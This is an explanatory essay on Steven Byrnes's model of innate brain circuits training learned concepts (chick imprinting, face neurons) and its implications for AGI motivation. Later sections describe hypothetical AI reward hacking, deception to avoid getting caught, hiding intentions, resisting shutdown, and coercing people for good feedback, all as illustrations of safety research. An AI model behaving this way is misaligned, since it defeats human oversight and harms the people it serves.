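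After the critical period, the Steering Subsystem always sends the assessor an error signal of zero, so the assessor never changes again. Its output now shows how closely the current view matches the object the gosling saw. The Steering Subsystem uses that output to reward the gosling for being near the object, looking at it, and planning to get near it.

Byrnes feels strongly that this sketch is "plausible", but says he has not read the literature deeply enough to know if it is correct. Most of that literature is about chicks, so what follows assumes that geese work much the same way.

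There is good evidence that imprinting involves a reward. In one experiment, researchers trained chicks on a red or a yellow object and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After an hour's training, the chicks chose the familiar colour. A simple following reflex would not make a chick press a pedal, so the sight of the object must be rewarding. After only 15 minutes, however, the chicks chose the other colour. McCabe suggests that a brief preference for slight novelty helps a chick learn what its mother looks like from different angles. A reward that only increases with resemblance would not produce this preference, so Byrnes would have to add something to it.

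There is also good evidence for a dedicated learning circuit. Chicks without an IMM cannot imprint, but they can still learn to tell two objects apart in other tasks. The IMM is therefore the obvious candidate for the MOMMY assessor, although it does more than report a single quantity, since chicks also need it to recognise individual birds. *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* describes a second store, in an unknown location, that can sustain the imprinting memory without the IMM by 26 hours after training.

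The detector is harder to assess. Chicks have many inborn preferences that could help them find a mother. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* notes that, besides heads, they like red things and things that move by themselves. If a detector has to fire before a chick can imprint on a red box, which has no head, it must respond to something simpler, such as colour or movement. Chicks also seem to learn the patterns on the walls of their pen just by living with them, which suggests that some visual learning needs no such detector.

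Imprinting may not need a teaching signal either. Patrick Bateson and Horn built a computer model in which connections strengthen when the units at both ends are active together. It reproduces many features of imprinting, including a sensitive period that imprinting itself ends. The real IMM is less orderly than such models, since its response to the object rises, falls and rises again over the first day. But the model shows that a chick could become attached to a box without a circuit that labels the box "mother", so imprinting alone is not evidence for Byrnes's ground-truth signal.

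Byrnes's proposal that the detector is in the tectum has little direct support in chicks. Researchers used a protein that marks recently active neurons to compare chicks that preferred an intact model fowl with chicks that preferred a scrambled one, and found no difference in the tectum. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, found that in chicks with no earlier visual experience, the sight of a stuffed hen raised activity in part of the amygdala, which belongs to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. Neither result rules out a detector in the tectum, because the detector might have been equally active in both groups of chicks in the first study, and the amygdala might have been responding to its output in the second.

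The permanent stop looks wrong, at least for chicks. Their sensitive period typically lasts several days but varies a lot, and injections of a thyroid hormone can extend it by several more days. In one experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball came to prefer the other one after spending a long time with it. In later experiments, the first preference eventually came back, whichever object the chicks had seen first.

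The chick must be able to store both objects, because an assessor that froze at 16 hours could not have learned the second, and one that overwrote itself would have lost the first. Learning may only seem to stop, because an imprinted chick avoids strange objects and so has little chance to learn about them. Byrnes could drop the freeze from his sketch and keep the rest, but he would then need to explain why the first attachment has an advantage.

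### Face neurons in chicks that had never seen a face

If Byrnes is right, the parts of a bird's forebrain that function like the cortex should learn from scratch. In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (2024), Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues looked there for neurons that respond to faces. Their six chicks hatched in the dark and lived alone in cages without reflective surfaces, and their caretakers wore black masks. When the chicks were 8 to 12 days old, the researchers recorded from 540 neurons in a region involved in categorising objects and making decisions. The chicks watched a screen showing dots inside the outline of a head.

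Forty-three neurons (8 per cent) responded selectively to two eyes above a beak. They distinguished this pattern from the same three dots upside down or in a line, and from the eyes or beak alone. Chance would have produced about 20 such neurons. Another 39 responded selectively to the beak alone. Using the face neurons' activity, a computer program correctly identified the face pattern 42 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing among the 11 patterns.

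Kobylkov and colleagues suspect that the detection happens lower in the brain. The region receives a lot of visual input through the tectum, and the program could pick out the face as early as 30 milliseconds after it appeared, although the way they smoothed the data makes that figure uncertain. If the tectum signals a face, some forebrain neurons will respond even if their own wiring is random, and Byrnes's division would still hold.

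Alternatively, the neurons may have become selective for faces by learning about other things. The chicks had never seen a face, but they had been looking around for a week. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition network on pictures with every face removed. Groups of units still came to respond selectively to faces, though less selectively than in a network trained with faces. A chick in a bare cage sees far less variety than such a network, so this explanation is weaker for the chicks, but the result means that responding selectively to faces without ever having seen one does not quite prove that the response is innate.

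The result would contradict Byrnes only if the genome builds face detectors in the forebrain. Silencing the tectum while recording from the forebrain of inexperienced chicks would help to settle this, since a built-in forebrain detector with another source of visual input should keep working. The same question arises for human newborns. Kobylkov and Vallortigara describe recordings of electrical activity from babies one to four days old, in which the response to face patterns seemed to come partly from the cortex. Those babies had already seen faces, so they may have learned the response. The cortex might also have received the signal from subcortical areas, but that is uncertain, because in adult monkeys the colliculus gets its own preference for faces by way of the cortex.

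In his exchange with Byrnes, Cannell also recalled reading that circuits in the fetal brain generate simple face-like patterns of activity by themselves, and that these patterns begin training the visual cortex before birth. Kobylkov and colleagues cite a report that human fetuses react more to an upright face pattern than to an inverted one. This would fit the possibility Cannell raised, but an inborn detector below the cortex would explain it equally well.

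This kind of training is compatible with learning from scratch, because Byrnes's definition allows learning before birth. The genome would provide a way to train the cortex instead of a finished face detector. A baby might then be born with a rough concept of a face, but the symbol grounding problem would remain.

However, the genome may contain more information about where to find the right neurons than Byrnes's argument suggests. Face patches appear in much the same places in every normally raised macaque. Arcaro and colleagues think this is because the visual system contains a map of the visual field from birth. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces train the part of the cortex that handles the centre of that field. In people, face selectivity may not even require vision. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that when people blind from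 birth touch 3D-printed faces, they show face-selective responses in the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face area.

A genome could therefore direct a connection to the right region without specifying the exact neurons. The targeting would be imprecise, since hand and face patches overlap in monkeys and the deprived monkeys had little or no face selectivity in the usual places. Byrnes already allows for something similar when he directs the MOMMY assessor towards visual inputs. Targeting the right region makes the assessor's task easier, but it still needs a signal that indicates which neurons there matter.

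None of these findings removes the need to connect inborn reactions to learned concepts, and most don't change the boundary between Byrnes's two subsystems. Proof of a built-in face detector in the forebrain would change it, because he would have to count some forebrain circuits as part of the steering subsystem. He could do that once or twice without weakening his theory much. But if he reclassified every innate circuit that researchers found there, his claim that whole regions learn from scratch would become true by definition, and therefore untestable.

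## What the model implies for giving an AGI its motivations

Byrnes's argument from animals to AGI has four steps:

1. A brain that learns its concepts from experience stores them in places that nobody could have predicted.
2. Evolution attaches inborn reactions to those concepts indirectly, through crude detectors that send training signals at roughly the right moments.
3. The programmer of a brain-like AGI faces the same problem, because the AGI has no concepts yet when its reward function is written.
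4. What the AGI ends up wanting will therefore depend largely on the signals the programmer builds in.

The evidence about snakes, faces and chicks bears on the claim about crude detectors. Byrnes seems wrong about how the colliculus gets its visual input, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because it only requires some innate source of training signals.

Byrnes argues that an AGI's motivations will depend heavily on its reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If someone swapped the signs, the same program would become very good at losing. His conclusion about AGI is still open to dispute, because a board game leaves little besides the reward to vary. Jacob Cannell argues in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that the training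 environment will matter most, and that an AGI raised on human language and culture will turn out much like a person.

Byrnes replies that parents can shape a child's behaviour at home, but an adult who has lived for years in a distant city picks up habits that work there. An AGI that never stops learning would do the same, so he thinks programmers should mostly forget about its "childhood environment". His own gosling example suggests that this goes too far. The gosling has the same innate drives as any other, but whether it follows a goose or a boot depends on what it saw on its first day.

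### Three kinds of drive

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives an AGI might have into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Would an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps an urge to attend to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Otherwise human | Compassion, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Mostly | Only if researchers work out how they operate and developers add them |
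| Wholly new | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

An AGI that starts out knowing nothing needs curiosity to start learning. Curiosity alone might lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever, so Byrnes suspects it will also need a drive to pay attention to people and speech, like the one that turns newborns towards faces.

Byrnes doesn't think an AGI will need compassion to be capable. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who could carry out elaborate plans and correctly say what was honourable, but didn't care about it. A developer who only wants a capable machine therefore doesn't need to find out how compassion works.

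Byrnes expects such a developer to write the most obvious reward function instead. Someone who wants an AI to increase a bank balance will reward it when the balance goes up. This works while the AI is weak. A more capable AI will discover that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking the bank's website. It will also have a reason to resist being switched off, since that would stop it from raising the balance further.

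Developers now deal with a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes argues that this will stop working once an agent can foresee the intervention and plan around it, perhaps by hiding its intentions. Until then these agents would keep improving and making money, so developers would get little warning.

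Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into a learner and an older steering part, sees no such danger. He argues that a cortex has no goals of its own, any more than a map does. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build a cortex alone, and that an AGI's safety will depend on the steering system attached to it. That answers Hawkins, but it doesn't show that most steering systems would be dangerous. Byrnes says that an AGI will seek power only if it cares about the state of the world well into the future. People care both about that and about how they behave in the present, and he thinks an AGI could too.

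His case for danger by default therefore depends on how hard it is to write a safe reward function. He gives the example of a penalty for lying. The penalty can only apply when someone catches the lie, so the AGI may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest.

### When there is nothing to see

Snakes and faces are easy cases because an innate circuit can detect their characteristic look. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes a harder one. An acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He believes people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, and the remark ought to trigger it. But no shape, sound or smell marks the remark as an insult, so to recognise it as one he has to know about Rita, politics and the way people hint at things.

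Byrnes begins his proposed solution with the example of a punch in the stomach. One Thought Assessor predicts when a person will cringe, and it has learned to respond to the thought "a punch in my stomach". The thought "a punch in his stomach" activates some of the same neurons, so the assessor responds to it too, but more weakly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "punch", "stomach" and "me" each add 0.3 to the assessor's output. Then "a punch in my stomach" produces an output of 0.9, and "a punch in his stomach" produces 0.6.

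Byrnes calls this brief, involuntary echo of someone else's feeling a transient empathetic simulation. It reaches the Steering Subsystem on a line whose meaning the genome has fixed, so an innate circuit can respond to it. The response can be unkind, such as envy at another person's happiness or pleasure at a rival's misfortune. The circuit might also consider how much one admires the other person. In Rita's case, it could turn an echo of her disdain into a negative reward, though Byrnes is still unsure how this drive works in detail.

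A problem with this scheme is that the observer isn't hurt when someone else takes the punch, so the ground-truth signal should correct the assessor for predicting a cringe. After enough corrections, the echoed feeling would disappear. Byrnes suggests that the Steering Subsystem withholds the correction when it detects that the feeling belongs to someone else. For this it needs another assessor, which learns to recognise thoughts about people and is trained by crude innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch. The detectors that turn a baby towards a face would therefore also help an adult to feel insulted. Byrnes now calls the signal that someone is thinking about another person the "social attention reflex".

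In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains why the person-recogniser has to stop learning when nobody is there. If the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, for example, a person could avoid the penalty by closing their eyes. The brain therefore needs a predictor that responds to the thought of a nearby spider and triggers a real penalty. The person-recogniser works in the same way. It learns only while people are physically present, but still responds to thoughts about them when they are absent. Byrnes thinks this is partly why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends.

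He contrasts this with reward functions he calls "behaviorist", which depend only on an agent's actions and their visible results. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are of this kind. An AI trained with one can learn that breaking the rules is worthwhile when nobody sees it. A person may feel bad just thinking about harming a stranger, even if nobody would find out, and Byrnes would like to give an AGI something similar.

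There is little evidence for transient empathetic simulation. Byrnes notices that he feels proudest at the moment he imagines a friend being impressed, and he can't think of another mechanism that fits his model. Researchers have found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting. This supports his view that social behaviour has an innate basis there, but it doesn't show that these cells respond to an animal's brief simulation of another's feelings.

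### Two routes to a well-motivated AGI

Byrnes considers two ways to give an AGI good motives. In what he calls "controlled AGI", programmers choose a motive, such as obeying the law, and try to install it directly. In "social-instinct AGI", they write a reward function modelled on human social instincts and let the AGI's desires develop from it. He thinks the social-instinct route could work in principle because some people turn out wise and kind.

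At the end of 2025 he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that both routes have "severe issues", which may have no solution. He fears that social instincts make people behave well only while they think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power, and an AGI might do neither. His main worry about controlled AGI is that the chosen motive may not last as the AGI learns and meets new situations.

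Byrnes now sees the two routes as points on a spectrum, which differ in how long the reward function keeps reshaping the AGI's desires. If the reshaping never stops, the AGI learns to exploit flaws in the reward, for example by kidnapping people's families to force those people to give it good feedback. If it stops early, the AGI keeps desires that may have unexpected results when it learns new things.

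### Misfiring cues and changing concepts

Goslings follow boots because their innate cues are crude. Programmers could build better detectors, and Byrnes points out that software can already tell human speech from other sounds. But a better detector only reduces accidental errors. A gosling doesn't look for things that fool its detector, whereas a capable AGI might. If it were rewarded whenever it detected a happy person, it might find it easier to produce pictures of happy people than to make people happy.

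A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* raised a different objection. The MOMMY assessor stops learning after the critical period, but the concepts it reads may keep changing, so its output could become less and less accurate. The reader thought this would be especially serious for an AGI that learns quickly.

Byrnes answered that forgetting might not be a problem, since brains are less prone to it than artificial networks. If it was, he doubted that it could be solved directly. An assessor could learn from its own confident judgements as if they were correct, but it might then drift into responding to noise. He suggested that an adolescent goose could switch to another mechanism, such as a liking for familiar geese. This may work for geese, but it doesn't show how a programmer could keep an AGI's motives attached to the right concepts.

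His later person-recogniser is a better answer, because every encounter with a real person can correct it. However, the corrections rely on crude cues for faces and voices. These can keep it responding to people, but they can't specify what compassion should mean in a situation nobody has faced before.

### Looking inside a trained model

Unlike the genome, a programmer can wait until the AGI has learned its concepts and then look for them. Byrnes based a proposal on this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine being completely won over by a personal hero who says the moon is wonderful. Anything connected with the moon would become attractive, from trading cards to space travel, and a plot to blow it up would be appalling. He suggests that the brain has given the concept "moon" a high value, which the concept passes on to every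 thought that contains it.

Programmers could do the same with "human flourishing". They would find the neurons that become active when the AGI hears the phrase, perhaps while it watches videos, and give them a very high value. They might set the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes admits that the neurons might really stand for "someone saying the words 'human flourishing'", so the programmers would have to check when else they were active. The concept might also break apart as the AGI learned more, and he admits that "we have no control over how that process will unfold". *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) is more favourable, counting this as one of the two most practical plans available, though it too calls them untested.

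Byrnes has since warned against relying on inspection alone. An AGI's model of the world could have millions of entries, some as hard to describe as a good salesperson's instincts, and it would keep changing. A company that paused its AGI to examine it might lose out to a careless competitor. The number of entries matters less if the plan is to find only one concept, but the constant change is still a problem.

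In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to a programmer. Before training an AI, a programmer who wants it to value trees can't write code that will read how many trees it believes there are. Similarly, the genome can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death. But it can attach a detector for cute faces to the eye, because the nerve cells there are in predictable places.

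Turner considers whether evolution got around this because concepts might end up in much the same place in every brain. He rejects the idea because people blind from birth have a very different layout but still care about others. However, researchers have found face-selective responses in blind people's fusiform gyrus, which weakens his argument somewhat by suggesting that some concepts have a predictable region.

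A critic replied to Turner that the newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from the body, which ties them to older circuits. The thought of an armed stranger, for instance, sets off an old fear response. Turner doubted that this gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The critic's mechanism is close to Byrnes's Thought Assessors and is compatible with Turner's main claim that the genome has no direct access to such concepts.

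Turner and Byrnes disagree more about the implications. Turner infers that human values arise from fairly simple innate machinery and a great deal of learning. Byrnes expects to find specific circuits for social instincts, and says they could be a complicated mess. A programmer would have much less to copy if Turner were right.

Cannell's account of how evolution solved the problem resembles Byrnes's. Cannell proposes that a simple innate circuit tends to be active at the same time as the learned circuit for the same thing, and that this correlation lets the two connect. He calls this "correlation-guided proxy matching" and cites imprinting as an example of what goes wrong when an animal's early surroundings are too unusual.

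Cannell's plan for AGI is more ambitious. The AGI would begin by pursuing its own power to act, and would learn to predict what others want along the way. Programmers would then connect those predictions to its own goals, so that it came to want what others want. They could find the relevant circuit in one trained AGI and reuse it in the next, which evolution could never do. Cannell would test the results in simulated worlds whose inhabitants don't know they are simulated. He acknowledges that the change from selfish to altruistic goals would be hard to manage. Byrnes also thinks simulated tests are very important, but he finds it hard to design them before there is a plan to test.

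### Language models

Words make it easier to activate the concepts in a large language model. A user who writes "be honest" can activate the model's concept of honesty without knowing which of its units represent it. But a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, as Byrnes's example of sociopaths shows, so activating a concept doesn't solve the problem of motivation.

Byrnes treats language models separately because he thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. He argues that imitation helps them follow instructions sensibly but stops them from going far beyond what people already know. He expects neither effect in a brain-like AGI, because it would learn mainly from reward. He also guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach his definition of AGI. They had not stopped improving by December 2026, and the limit he describes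 is hard to reconcile with the new results they have produced in mathematics. His distinction also becomes less clear as developers train language models more with rewards. In *Reward Function Design* he says his warning about behaviorist rewards would apply equally to a language model that owed most of its ability to such training.

### What researchers could do next

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to figure out how human social instincts work before anyone figures out how the cortex learns. Progress on these instincts is slow, partly because the hypothalamus is small and deep in the brain, and partly because human instincts may differ from those of rats. He also wants AI researchers to study reward functions in their own right. He complains that a 300-page textbook on learning from reward typically has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

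Asterisk's essay on Byrnes's work supports his view that some of the most useful ideas for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering system trains the learner. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist Byrnes counts among his collaborators and test readers, argues for mapping the brain's connections to find the circuits behind social instincts. Such a map could show whether the brain has the pathways Byrnes's theory requires. Researchers would still have to record from those pathways to learn what signals they carry.

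The superior colliculus has become less important to this programme. Byrnes used to list reverse-engineering it among the projects he hoped others would take up. He removed it in September 2026, explaining that learning what he still doesn't understand about the colliculus would not help with AGI safety.
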